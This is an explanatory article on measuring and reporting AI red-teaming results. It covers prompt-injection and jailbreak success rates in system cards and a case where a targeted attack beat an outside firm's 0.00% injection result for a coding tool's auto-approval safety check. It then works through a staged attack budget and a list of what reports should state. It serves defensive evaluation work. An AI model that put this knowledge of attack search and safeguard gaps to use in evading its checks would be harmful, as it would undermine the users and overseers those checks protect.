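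AI developers publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down prompt-injection results by type of product, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure fell to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. Any one of these figures alone would be misleading about the model.

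A success rate can be hard to interpret even when the number of attempts is known. Digital Applied (2026), a web agency, quotes the card for Claude Fable 5 as reporting a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Quoted on its own, 0.41% could be the share of scenarios that an attacker broke within 200 attempts, or the share of all attempts that succeeded. In the second case, if every scenario were equally vulnerable, an attacker with 200 attempts at each would break about 56% of the scenarios.

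Some clean results don't include a failure rate. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". This wording suits an optimised search because it doesn't imply a probability, but the result's value depends on how hard the testers tried.

Developers are also moving away from fixed tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes a model the company trained to attack its other models, partly because its latest models already scored near the maximum on the commonly used robustness tests. A near-perfect score on such a test therefore no longer distinguishes one leading model from another.

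Another recent case shows that a clean result does not rule out an attack that often works. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Anthropic commissioned a test of Auto Mode, a setting in its coding tool Claude Code that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. An outside firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each and reported that 0.00% of the attacks succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

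The two decimal places overstate the test's precision, since one success in 720 attempts would have been 0.14%. Even if all 720 attempts had been independent, the true rate could have been as high as 0.42% by the rule of three. With only 72 scenarios, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could have been vulnerable. No number of repeats would have predicted Rehberger's result, because the attack wasn't from the distribution the firm had tested.

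### A worked budget

Suppose a developer can generate and judge 400,000 replies and has 60 hours of expert time. It has 200 harmful requests that the model should refuse, and an optimised attack that uses as much computation on each request as 5,000 replies.

The first 3,000 replies in the budget go to prompts drawn at random from ordinary use, one reply per prompt. If none fails, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound of 0.1% on the failure rate in ordinary use. This sample has to stay separate from the rest of the test, whose harmful requests don't represent ordinary use.

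The tester next runs a random baseline of 100 altered prompts for each of the 200 harmful requests, which gives 20,000 replies. The tester should make all 100 attempts on a request even after one produces a safety failure, because the number of failures on each request shows how p varies between requests. Suppose 110 requests produce at least one failure and 90 produce none.

The tester can then fit a Beta distribution to these counts, as Feng and colleagues did, to forecast the gain from more sampling. If the share of unbroken requests falls as N^(−α), one more attempt at each of them breaks a fraction of about α/N. Each newly broken request therefore takes about

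N/α

attempts. If the optimised attack costs as much as K replies per request and breaks a share Q of the remaining requests, it uses K/Q replies for each one it breaks. The tester should switch to it when N/α is greater than K/Q, or

N > αK/Q.

To estimate Q, the tester tries the optimiser on ten of the 90 unbroken requests, which uses the equivalent of 50,000 replies. If it breaks four, the estimate of Q is 0.4, and with α at 0.3 the switch should come after 0.3 × 5,000/0.4, or 3,750, attempts per request. With only ten requests tested, the true value of Q could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, which would put the switch between about 2,000 and 12,000 attempts. A larger pilot would narrow the range but leave less of the budget for the test itself.

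| Stage | Replies, or equivalent computation | Requests newly broken | Requests still unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of ordinary use | 3,000 | Not applicable | 200 |
| 100 random attempts per request | 20,000 | 110 | 90 |
| Pilot of the optimiser | 50,000 | 4 | 86 |
| Random attempts up to 3,750 per request | 143,000 | 57 | 29 |
| Optimised attack on the rest | 145,000 | 12 | 17 |
| Human testers, 60 hours | About 20,000 | 9 | 8 |
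| 100 repeats of each successful prompt | 19,200 | Not applicable | 8 |

The figures for requests broken are invented, but all except the human testers' figure follow from the assumptions above. In the fourth stage, the tester stops work on a request once a person has confirmed a failure. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of replies, that stage produces about 140 false alarms, which take a little over an hour to read.

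This order saves computation because each stage leaves fewer requests for the methods that need more of it. Running the optimiser on all 200 requests from the start would have taken as much computation as generating a million replies. The tester has probably overestimated the optimiser's success in the fifth stage, because requests that produce no failures in 3,750 attempts are likely to be harder to optimise against than those in the pilot.

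The human testers come last because their time is scarcest, and each of the 17 remaining requests gets about three and a half hours. The testers should know how the defences work, since a real attacker might. Trying any new technique they find on other requests, with random alterations, takes little extra computation. The final repeats measure how reliably each successful prompt works.

The plan has to change for the best-defended models, because the random baseline may find no failures. The tester then can't estimate α from the counts, and should move on to the optimiser as soon as the pilot shows that it works. If the budget is only 20,000 replies, the baseline would use all of them, and the tester would have to rely on random sampling alone.

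### What a report has to state

Readers can check a coverage claim only if they know what the test sampled and how hard it searched. A report should therefore include:

- the exact version of the model, the type of product it ran in and which safeguards were on;
- where the requests came from, how many there were and how the tester varied them;
- the number of attempts at each request and the number that failed, with the temperature and a check that the replies were really different;
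- whether each success rate is a share of attempts or a share of requests, and the number of attempts allowed;
- who or what judged the replies, and how often the judge missed failures or raised false alarms;
- for each optimised attack, the method, the feedback it used, what its designers knew about the defence, and the computation and human hours it took;
- the rule for stopping, and any changes to the model or its safeguards during the test.

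A developer can publish all of this without releasing any harmful prompts. For the invented test, it could claim with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than 0.1% of prompts like those in its sample of ordinary use. It could also report that no attack succeeded on 8 of the 200 harmful requests, despite 3,750 random attempts, one optimised attack and about three and a half hours of expert work on each. It would have no basis for estimating the probability that a different attack would succeed on those eight.
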